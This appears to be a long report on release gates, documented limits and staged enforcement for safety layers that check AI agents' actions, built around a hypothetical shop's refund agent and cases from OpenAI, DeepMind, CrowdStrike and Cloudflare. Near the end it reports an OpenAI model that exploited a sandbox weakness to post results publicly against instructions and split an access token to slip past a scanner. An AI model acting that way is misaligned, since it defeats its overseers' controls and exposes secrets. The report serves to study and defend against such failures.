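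OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applies the idea much earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Such a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

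The documents would cover the model's training, isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. Someone who did not write the case writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

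OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, while Waymo had used its review process for several years. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. Both companies describe their own procedures, so their accounts are better evidence of what a thorough review might contain than of how well it works.

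The shop could easily copy the dissent report. One employee could spend a day arguing in writing that the layer should stay in shadow mode, and the developers would have to reply before anybody decided. The individual veto needs more care, because a reviewer at OpenAI who refuses a training run prevents the risky activity from starting, whereas if somebody at the shop refuses to release the layer, the agent continues to pay refunds with nothing to stop it. A refusal should therefore require the shop to decide whether the agent may keep its refund tool while the layer stays in shadow mode.

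### Outside evaluators and their price

Waymo relies on separate reviewers within the company, and OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

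Letting others rerun a test is cheaper than independent evaluation but achieves less. Soni has published the software and tests, so anybody can check the reported figures. Rerunning the same 432 attacks would reveal a false result but not an attack that Soni hadn't thought of. Outsiders are most useful for writing new attacks, judging doubtful cases and finding ways around the layer that its builders missed. The shop's own staff can run the load tests and log checks, because anybody can verify the results.

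Suppose an outside tester charges $1,500 a day and needs ten days for a full evaluation. The $15,000 bill is more than two and a half times the $5,600 that refund fraud would cost the shop in a year with no layer, so a full evaluation isn't worth paying for to protect refunds alone. It might be worthwhile for a layer that guards customer records. Alternatively, the tester could spend two days on bypass routes and deletions for $3,000 and leave the rest to staff.

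Besides charging a fee, the tester may need access to customers' chats, which creates a privacy risk, and the release has to wait for the results. A shop that updated its layer every month and repeated the full evaluation each time would pay $180,000 a year, so it would have to set a rule for which changes need only a partial retest.

A vendor with 500 customers could share one $15,000 evaluation among them for $30 each. That evaluation could test how well the layer judges refunds, but it wouldn't reveal that one shop's agent can read the payment provider's password. An evaluator who works for the vendor also has a reason to keep the vendor happy. Before relying on the result, the shop should ask for the full list of tests and failures and the version of the layer that the evaluator tested.

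## How should documented limits affect the decision?

A thorough evaluation produces a list of things the layer gets wrong and things nobody tested. Each entry is a documented limit, a written statement of where a component fails, where its developers have not tested it, or where people should not use it. Suppose the report on the shop's layer contains three:

- The agent has a second tool, which imports spreadsheets and can change hundreds of customer records in one call. The layer cannot see these bulk edits.
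- The developers tested the layer only on chats in English.
- Under heavy load, the layer may take too long to return a verdict.

A documented limit can affect a release decision in four ways. It can prevent the release, narrow the operating envelope (the tasks, tools, users and conditions for which the evidence holds), require a compensating measure, or be accepted by a named person until a set date. These categories are this report's own, but they are close to the advice in the University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, which suggests changing the design, restricting operation, gathering more information or accepting the risk. York's list describes work for engineers, while a gate review must end in a decision that day, so the release has to wait if the missing information matters enough.

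### A case for each effect

Some limits must block release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A fault like that has to be fixed before the system goes into service, because a warning in the manual would not be enough.

AANA's *Product Boundary* limits the first deployable version to customer support, where it checks draft replies and planned messages before customers see them. One of its checkers tests whether verified account evidence supports a promised refund. The document also lists what the software does not replace, including identity verification and the company's own refund records. A shop that used it to verify a customer's identity would be using it outside its stated boundary.

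A measure meant to compensate for a known limit can also fail. In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recounts that the software repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian and did not brake in time. Emergency braking was off, and the safety driver, who was supposed to make up for the software's limits, was not paying attention. A release gate that relies on a person to cover a known gap should therefore require evidence that the person can do it.

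Acceptance is the easiest of the four to abuse. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that it can become detached from the evidence behind it. For example, an executive accepts a risk based on a summary, and an operator later encounters it as a confusing system state. An auditor may then have to work out whether the accepted risk matched the system that was running. The record should therefore name the person who accepted the risk, the evidence they saw and the version of the layer. It also needs an end date, because the agent, its tools and its customers will change.

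### Deficits, defeaters and doubts

In safety engineering, an assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that weakens a safety argument. According to York's guidance, there will always be some deficits, because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings. The English-only tests leave one, because nobody knows whether the layer works well in Spanish.

It helps to record what kind of gap each documented limit is. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) marks some safety requirements "not established" and others "unaddressed". One limit on risk was not established because the test runs were clustered by task and nobody knew how closely they matched real use. Another requirement was unaddressed because the evaluation had no method for testing it. In 49 runs, no method found a failure, but the paper does not count these runs as compliant because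 each method could detect only the failures it was looking for. The shop's list should likewise distinguish tests the layer failed from tests nobody ran.

A defeater is a reason to think that a claim may be false or that its evidence is inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for writing assurance cases. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. If the shop claims that the layer checks every change to a customer record, the claim is false because the spreadsheet tool can change records without that check. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, though the claim may still be true. Even if the English tests are sound, they provide almost no evidence about chats in Spanish.

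More testing could give the shop enough evidence for its claim about Spanish. Testing won't help with the claim about record changes, so the shop has to change either the system or that claim.

Under the rules that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top of the argument. So the untested languages would leave the shop without support for the claim that the layer is fit to enforce its verdicts in all chats. The shop could drop the part of the claim that the evidence doesn't support by narrowing the envelope to English chats. The defeater would then no longer apply, and the shop would need no new tests.

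Readers can easily miss gaps in the evidence when a long argument explains how a system works. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments, one for why the system is safe and another for why anybody should trust the first. At the shop, the spreadsheet tool belongs in the first argument and the English-only tests in the second.

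Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will always remain after people have tried to remove them. In their view, a case can still justify its conclusion if people have examined these residual doubts and made a conscious decision about each. It loses that justification if someone has recorded a doubt but nobody has decided what to do about it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how Google DeepMind handled documented limits in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and said the case would still hold in the near future. But it neither estimated the residual risks nor explained why they were acceptable.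 The reviewers concluded that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case whose defeaters remain unmitigated. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

Somebody should review the accepted limits together, because small doubts can add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through part of an argument with seven uncertain elements, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident that all seven hold requires about 99.3% confidence in each. A manager who accepts seven limits one at a time, each with a 1% chance of defeating the claim, may have accepted a total risk of up to 7% without noticing.

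The arithmetic is a reason for caution, but it can't be used to set a pass mark. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from their professional networks who had worked on real cases. The most common methods of gaining confidence were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and working through checklists, and most interviewees distrusted numerical scores. An experiment in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives some support to their distrust. Fifty copies of a language model estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold, and seven of the eight average estimates fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much in deciding which defeater to deal with first.

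### Release inside a tested envelope

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends releasing agents only within validated operating envelopes. Its term is "operational design domain", which comes from automated driving and means the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Developers first describe families of situations that match the intended use, then add families meant to cause trouble, such as unfamiliar inputs, planted instructions and very long tasks. The agent then passes through three tiers of gates:

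| Tier | Where the agent runs | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replays of past incidents | No failure that an earlier version avoided |
| 1 | Simulations and isolated test systems | Catastrophes and successful attacks below set limits, and no serious data leaks |
| 2 | Shadow mode or a small share of live traffic | Few anomalies, with automatic rollback after a violation |

The survey's example limit for tier 1 is a catastrophe in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test episodes. It calls this a rule of thumb and doesn't derive it. By the earlier formula, a shop would need about 3,000 such episodes without a catastrophe to support this limit. The survey also puts shadow mode and limited live use in the same tier, although only limited live use can harm a customer. A shop that copied the scheme would have to add its own gate between them.

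An envelope also has to be precise enough that someone can notice when the system leaves it. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this included all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. "English-language refunds of up to $200" is a better envelope because software can test each part of it while the agent runs. When an agent meets conditions outside the envelope, the survey suggests a cautious fallback, such as restricting it to reading data or asking a person to approve its actions.

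When a safety layer is restricted to certain inputs, it needs a fallback that limits what the agent can do on the rest. If the shop restricts an ordinary feature to English chats, Spanish-speaking customers don't get the feature. If it restricts the safety layer to English chats and changes nothing else, the agent keeps paying refunds in Spanish without any check, and a thief can get around the layer by switching languages.

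### The shop's three limits

Each limit can become a condition for release, a check that runs afterwards and an event that reopens the decision.

| Limit | Effect | Release condition | Runtime check | Reopening event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see bulk edits | Prevents release until the agent loses the second tool | A bulk edit from the agent's account fails | Compare record changes with verdicts every hour | The agent gains a tool, or a change has no verdict |
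| Tested only in English | Narrows the envelope to English chats | Refunds in other chats go to a person | Detect the language of every message | Tests in another language finish, or the detector misses a chat |
| May time out under load | Requires a compensating measure; a manager accepts the remaining delays | At twice the usual peak traffic, refunds without a verdict wait | Count late verdicts | Traffic exceeds the tested level, or staff find more than 5 waiting refunds in a day |

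The layer that guards refunds relies on the recorded owner of each order, and a bulk edit in the spreadsheet tool could change that record. The limit therefore affects refunds as well as records.

The condition has to apply to the agent's permissions, because the agent could still use the tool if the layer stayed in shadow mode. The hourly comparison is only a backup, since a great deal of damage can happen in an hour. Barrett and colleagues use the case of the trading firm Knight Capital to show that one change through a privileged route can cause severe harm when ordinary controls fail. In 2012, faulty software at the firm sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost it over $460 million.

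For the language limit, suppose 8% of the agent's 2,000 daily actions come from chats in other languages, and a tenth of all actions are refunds. Staff would then approve 16 refunds a day, which would take about half an hour at two minutes each. Customers who write in Spanish would also wait longer for their money.

The shop can widen the envelope when it has the evidence. On the earlier figures, catching 23 independent Spanish-language frauds without a miss would support the 12% limit on the miss rate. Supporting the 0.1% limit on false blocks would take about 3,000 acceptable Spanish-language actions without a false block. If half of the non-English actions are in Spanish, collecting those 3,000 would take about five weeks in shadow mode.

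The compensating measure for timeouts is to hold any refund that has no verdict. If one verdict in 200 is late, that is about 10 actions a day, one of them a refund. The customer-service manager could reasonably accept one delayed refund a day. But the load test covered only twice the usual peak, and the holiday sales may exceed that, so the acceptance should expire before the sales start.

The shop must also decide in advance what will happen on that date if nobody has acted. Returning the layer to shadow mode would remove the protection just as traffic rose. A safer default is to send all refunds to staff. At 200 refunds a day, this would take nearly seven hours of work, which would give the shop a strong incentive to repeat the load test in time.

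Some events that reopen the decision are harder to foresee. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They note that DeepMind's case relies on the absence of certain abilities, some of which developers are actively working to improve. The shop is in a similar position if it keeps giving its agent new tools. Whoever grants a new tool should have to check the list of limits first.

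### When the limit is the harm itself

If the shop bought the layer mainly to protect customer records, a notice of the bulk-edit limit would contradict the reason for buying it, because the layer does not protect records from the tool that can change hundreds of them at once.

One reasonable argument for releasing the layer despite its documented limits is that, if nothing else changes, some protection is better than none. The layer would still stop a wrongful deletion of a single record. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it deployed imperfect classifiers instead of waiting.

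The argument holds only if nothing else changes. If the shop gives the agent access to more records because the layer is now enforcing, or lets a manual check lapse, the release can leave the records less safe than before. The release decision should therefore account for what people will do differently once the layer is on. If a documented limit concerns the central harm, the gate should rule out any new authority that depends on the missing protection. Wu could release an observer that was unable to detect 16 of 24 past incidents partly because it was described as only reading text and a person still reviewed the system every week.

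Attackers make such a limit worse, because a thief who learns about the second tool can choose to use it. The shop therefore can't accept the gap just because few harmful edits have gone through it so far.

Barrett and colleagues refuse to accept residual risk while defeaters remain unmitigated. That rule suits a system that could cause severe harm, but it is too strict for an $80 refund, where the owner can estimate the loss and afford it. The shop should either fix the limitation that affects its records or stop claiming that the layer protects them.

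No layer is guaranteed to stop attacks that its builders haven't imagined, so some limits on the central harm can't be removed. The usual answer is to monitor for new attacks after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the monitoring may also miss something, and that nobody can estimate that risk without knowing what the monitoring has to detect. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover. For the shop, that means keeping a backup of its records that the agent's account can't access. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the agent could delete both.

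### Is it enough to disclose a limit?

One view is that a developer should publish a layer's limits and let users decide whether to use it, because users often know more about their own circumstances than the developer. The English-only limit doesn't affect a shop whose customers all write in English, and a developer who withheld the layer until it worked in ten languages would leave that shop unprotected for no benefit. Anthropic publishes the 17% miss rate it measured for Claude Code's action checker, and a programmer with good backups may reasonably accept that rate.

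Disclosure also lets others criticize a developer's reasoning. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case, which they could do only because DeepMind had published it. They called it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Penalizing developers for the limits they disclose would encourage them to disclose fewer.

The first objection is that people may not read or understand the limit. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, official investigations of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, suggest that drivers may misunderstand what it can't do and take over too late. An employee at the shop who sees a refund marked "approved" at the end of a long shift is unlikely to remember that the layer was never tested in Spanish.

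An employee who reads about a limit may also be unable to act on it, because they can't take a tool away from the agent or change what the layer does after a timeout. The people harmed may never have had the chance to read about the limit at all. If a bulk edit deletes a customer's records, the vendor's disclosure to the shop doesn't help that customer. Public disclosure can also help thieves, who could use a list of languages in which a fraud check may not work. A vendor can reduce this problem by giving exact details only to its own customers, such as the shop.

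Disclosing a limit is enough when the person who reads the disclosure can act on it and will bear the loss. The shop's owner meets these conditions for refund fraud, so a clear statement to the owner may be enough if the limit is modest. For failures involving customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, so the gate should require a restriction or another safeguard. It should also require one when false blocks fall mainly on one group of customers.

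### What NIST and the EU ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework, organizations should document what an AI system doesn't know or can't do, how people will oversee its output, and how far its results hold outside the conditions in which it was developed. They should also record risks they can't measure and the residual risks to buyers and users, then decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. Residual risk should stay within the organization's tolerance, but the framework doesn't set that tolerance. Following the framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

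Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding only for high-risk systems and requires their providers to supply instructions describing each system's capabilities and limitations. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its performance or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a high-risk system, all three of the shop's limits would probably belong in the instructions.

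The instructions go to the deployer, the organization that uses the system, and not to the people the system affects. The Act also requires providers to do more than inform deployers. Under Article 9, they must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the risks they can't remove, and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses on the Act's own list, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

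A layer isn't high-risk just because it counts as a "safety component". The Act's 2024 text defines the term as a component of a product or AI system that performs a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A layer that stops an agent's harmful actions arguably fits the first half. To be high-risk, though, the component must generally belong to a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws the Act lists, such as certain machinery, or must help run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. According to the Act's preamble, infrastructure components meant solely for cybersecurity don't count.

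Article 13 would therefore probably not apply to a layer that checks refunds, or to one made only of human-written rules. It could apply if the agent itself were high-risk. For example, the provider of a hiring agent with a built-in safety layer would have to describe any limit of the layer that affected the whole system's performance. A shop not covered by the law can still use Article 13 as a checklist and ask its vendor for the same information in the contract.

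## How should enforcement be phased in and withdrawn?

Once the shop has removed the spreadsheet tool, limited the layer to English chats and arranged to hold refunds that have no verdict, it can begin to enforce verdicts. It can do this in several stages rather than all at once, and each stage produces evidence that shadow mode can't.

| Stage | What happens to the kettle refund | New evidence |
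|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent pays it, and an employee gets an immediate alert | Whether staff read alerts, agree with them and act in time |
| Approval | It waits until a person decides | How long cases wait, how well staff decide, and what customers do meanwhile |
| Blocking the clearest or gravest cases | The layer blocks it because the order belongs to someone else; doubtful refunds go to a person | Whether blocks take effect, and what the agent does next |
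| Blocking for a small share of activity | The layer blocks it if the customer belongs to a trial group | How the trial group fares compared with everybody else |

The shop can skip stages, change their order or keep different tools at different stages. Warnings add little for refunds, because the agent pays within seconds, before anyone opens the alert. Requiring approval is a bigger step, because a wrong verdict makes a customer wait and takes a few minutes of an employee's time, but the customer still gets the refund if the employee notices the mistake.

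A case is clear if the layer is very unlikely to be wrong about it, and grave if the action would do a lot of damage. The kettle refund is clear because the order record names another customer, but at $80 it isn't grave. Clear cases are a good place to start blocking because they produce few false blocks. The earlier cost formula can justify blocking grave cases even when most of the layer's flags are wrong.

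### Two published sequences

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, part of its guide to workflows in which AI agents act on code repositories, recommends four steps. A workflow first only writes reports, then previews the changes it would make ("staged mode"). If a preview isn't enough, the workflow makes real changes to a temporary repository that nobody depends on. Finally, it gets permission to change the live repository.

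GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation", which is confusing here because the workflow's changes do take effect, though on a safe target. GitHub recommends it for problems that a preview can't reveal, such as wrong permissions or two runs making the same change. The shop's equivalent is a test copy of the store where the layer really blocks but the payment tool moves no money. Wu could have found the disconnected mode switch this way. GitHub also advises saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later, and recording whether a person or a program made each correction.

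*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) proposes a longer sequence for a system that converts each agent action into a standard description, so that rewording a command doesn't get it past a rule. The system first observes, then warns operators, then requires approval for high-impact actions. The next stage, dual control, requires two different people to approve actions in areas such as payments. In quarantine, the system restricts or blocks high-impact actions with incomplete records or missing signatures. The last stage, external assurance, exports evidence to auditors and customers but doesn't block any actions.

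Each step in GitHub's sequence gives the agent more power, while most steps in Wang's give the checker more power over the agent. A shop could use both by testing on a copy of the store before requiring any approvals on the live one. Neither sequence includes a stage where blocking is turned on for only a small share of activity.

Wang also says what evidence each posture needs. To issue warnings, for example, the system must distinguish a dangerous command from a harmless search that contains the same words. To require approvals, it must also recognize a dangerous command hidden inside another. This is more useful than a list of stages alone, but Wang has not tested whether the order works. The system got perfect scores on a benchmark of 384 variants, which Wang built and describes as regression evidence. The company's own coding hook still runs in observe mode during normal development.

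### How much does a small share protect?

The shop's agent proposes about 200 refunds a day. If the shop enforces the layer's decisions for only 10% of customers and the layer wrongly blocks all their refunds, it will stop about 20 a day instead of 200, and staff can pay those by hand. The shop should assign customers rather than individual requests to the trial group, because a customer who faced enforcement on only some requests would belong to neither group. Anthropic also released Claude Code's action checker in stages.

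The shop can compare the trial group with the other 90% of accounts. In a month the group would produce about 600 refund requests. If 5% of such requests normally lead to a complaint, an increase to 10% would stand out, but an increase to 6% could easily be mistaken for chance. A thief can open new accounts until one falls outside the group, so the shop has to keep its existing checks on those accounts.

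A small trial group limits the total harm only if the harm from each action is also limited. Suppose the shop stops its morning review of refunds for the trial group, and the payment tool blocks any refund over $200. Even if every refund in the group were fraudulent, the shop would lose at most $4,000 a day. But if one call can erase the whole customer database, restricting that call to 10% of customers makes the loss about a tenth as likely without reducing its size.

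The shop would also learn almost nothing about deletions from the trial. At 3 wrongful attempts a year, one would occur in the trial group about every three years. Deletions should therefore skip this stage, and a person should approve every one from the first day. A gradual release would make sense if each call could delete only one record, the agent had a small daily quota, and the database kept deleted records for 30 days, because a mistake would then be limited and reversible.

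### When the protection causes the failure

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop malicious programs early. On July 19, 2024, an update crashed computers around the world. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, put the number at 8.5 million, which is a very small share of all Windows devices but was enough to cause a global disaster.

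CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a mismatch that had gone unnoticed for months. The definition of a new detection feature listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests and the early detection rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. On July 19, a new rule required a specific value for that input. The program that validated rules was written as if all 21 inputs existed, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, the software then read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

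The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), so a component can do severe damage even when it is only recording. CrowdStrike released it because the feature had passed a stress test in March, staff trusted the validator, and four earlier releases had gone well. By the zero-failure formula, four releases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and none of the four had used the faulty input.

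CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online. The company had released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a data file, and such files went out without those precautions. CrowdStrike promised to test every new rule, release rules to successively larger groups with a waiting period between them, and let customers choose when to accept them. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* lists the staged release as completed.

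Cloudflare had a similar gap between software and data in November 2025, when an oversized file for its bot detector crashed its proxy. Prince traces the file to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate entries. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack. Restoring an older file solved most of the problem, but it took hours because nobody had known what to roll back. Meanwhile, many customers couldn't change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that was down. The shop should be able to switch its layer off without going through the layer.

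Less than three weeks later, withdrawing a component caused another outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were increasing how much of each web request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. They released that change gradually. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic. Unlike the first change, though, the command to disable it reached every server within seconds. The engineers had used the same kill switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. An older version of the proxy skipped the test rules as instructed, then failed when it looked for their results. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

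Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. The rollback rehearsal that the gate already requires should therefore cover each type of rule that staff may need to disable.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) committed the company to releasing configuration changes as carefully as software. Each team would define in advance how to recognize success, how the release would proceed and what to do if it failed, and the system would automatically reverse a failing change. In May, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it had finished this work and that it expects the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The company doesn't report testing this by repeating the fault, although it did rehearse emergency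 access with more than 200 staff.

Both companies had sent changes everywhere at once because attackers move quickly. A shop that discovers a new refund scam will also want to act quickly. But if it tries the new rule on 10% of customers for an hour, only about 8 refunds will go through without that rule, a small risk to accept to find out whether the rule blocks everybody.

### Triggers for rollback and for a new gate

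Before release, the shop should list which events require an immediate return to an earlier stage and which require new evidence before it makes any change.

| Event | Immediate response | Evidence needed to go forward |
|---|---|---|
| A new model for the agent | Keep the old model running | Attack and bypass tests, then a shadow period, with the new model |
| A new tool | Deny the agent access to it | Tests of that tool and of what it can change |
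| A new policy or rule | Keep the old rule until the new one passes a replay, then try it on a small share | False blocks and misses under the new rule |
| A new group of users | Send their refunds to staff | Results from that group |
| A breached threshold | Return the affected actions to the approval stage | The cause, and new results after the repair |
| An incident | Suspend the tool involved and preserve the records | A replay of the incident, and a new decision at the gate |

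A threshold should allow for chance. The shop earlier set its limit at 0.1% of acceptable actions, or about 2 false blocks a day. If it retreated after any day with 3, it would retreat often. Assuming that false blocks occur independently, a layer exactly at the limit would produce 8 or more in one day about once in two and a half years. Eight is therefore a reasonable trigger for an immediate retreat, and the shop can use the monthly total to check for slower deterioration.

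A lack of blocks can also be a trigger. A layer that normally blocks 2 actions a day has about one chance in 400 of going three days without a block. If that happens, somebody should send a forbidden refund from the test account to check that the layer still blocks it.

Anyone on duty should be able to move the layer back a stage, but only the people who approved the release should be able to move it forward again. Otherwise an employee who is tired of complaints could restore full enforcement before anyone has found the cause of the problem that prompted the rollback.

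### Evidence that expires when the version changes

Many of these triggers follow from the principle that evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company MewDesign applies this to agents that write and release its software. Each approval names an exact version of the code, the permitted action and the environment, so approval for the test environment doesn't cover production. Each approval can be used only once.

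The same rule applies to test results. If H is the current version, the software can advance only if, for every required claim q, there is a record e with

e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass.

In one case, a person approved a version at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that the version was running correctly in the test environment. At 14:59, a review produced a new version, so the earlier approval and results immediately lapsed. About an hour later, a reviewing agent found passing checks from an earlier state of the code and stopped instead of reusing them.

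This single episode doesn't show how reliably the system rejects old evidence. In the whole audit, the system locked the versions of five proposed changes, of which three went on to a test release and two stopped. The system's main designer also carried out the audit. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the code could still change between the check and the action that follows it.

The rule also delayed a person's approval. They had approved the plan for the same change at 05:59 but added extra words, so the system didn't accept the approval, and the correct wording arrived more than two hours later. MewDesign's agents also post through a person's account, so readers of the public record can't clearly distinguish human comments from automated ones. At the shop, approvals should come from an account that the agent cannot use.

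For the shop, a version should include the layer's code, rules, thresholds and any model it uses as a judge, along with the agent's model, instructions and tools. A version number that covered only code would not have changed before the CrowdStrike crash or either Cloudflare outage. Order records change all day, so they can't be part of the version, but the layer can reject a file that is too large or has the wrong number of fields.

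The rule would be too burdensome if it treated every change alike. The shop can decide in advance that new wording in a customer's notice needs only a quick check, a new threshold needs error rates recalculated from stored scores, and a new judge model needs the full set of tests. Wang applies the same principle to single actions, where an approval lapses if the target, policy, user or session changes, so an employee's approval of a refund for one kettle doesn't cover the next order.

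### When shadow mode is no longer safe

While the layer was in shadow mode, the shop's staff read its log each morning and tried to recover bad refunds. After six months of enforcement, the manager may have given them other work. If so, returning the layer to shadow mode would leave the shop less protected than before the release, because the layer would no longer block bad refunds and nobody would be trying to recover them.

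CrowdStrike trusted its validator and its earlier releases, which gives limited support for this worry. But that example is about testing before a release, and doesn't measure how quickly people stop watching a system that works.

How the shop should withdraw enforcement depends on what went wrong. If the layer is blocking honest customers and staff still check refunds, returning it to shadow mode is reasonable. If the layer is missing frauds, shadow mode would also let through the ones it catches, so it is better to keep enforcing and add human approval. If nobody trusts the layer's verdicts, the shop can take the refund tool away from the agent, or restore the last version of the layer that worked, provided the agent and its tools haven't changed since.

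Human approval is a safe fallback only if staff can spare nearly seven hours a day for it and any refunds they can't get to are held. Staff can stay in practice by checking 20 randomly chosen refunds a day during normal enforcement, which takes 40 minutes. The shop should also release held cases gradually when service returns. After Cloudflare repaired its network in November 2025, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes.

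### OpenAI's pause and return

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew and later restored a whole AI model. The company had given some employees monitored access to the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. Tests before this limited release had not revealed how persistently the model would try to get around restrictions.

In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. In another task, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token.

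OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue, so it operates at the approval stage. The shop's layer similarly needs to examine refunds together, because a thief could split a $600 fraud into three requests that each stay within the $200 limit.

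Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always attempt the same action in the replay, so the improvement is hard to measure.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. If the shop's agent tried to delete the customer database and failed because the connection was slow, the shop should count that as a serious miss.

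OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often. MewDesign's rule would require a new replay for each adjustment, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it ran any.

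## How did one coding agent's action checker become the default?

OpenAI's monitor leaves the final decision to the user, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now leaves fewer decisions to the user. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it used to ask for approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model with instructions for judging actions) makes most of those decisions instead. The classifier is a safety layer in enforcing mode, and it went from an optional preview to the default in under five months.

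### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers. The company warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In June, Anthropic (2026) offered auto mode as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it became generally available on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to turn it on.

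According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, beginning with version 2.1.283. Anthropic's change log (2026) listed a later version by October 6. Unattended automated runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organizations with settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

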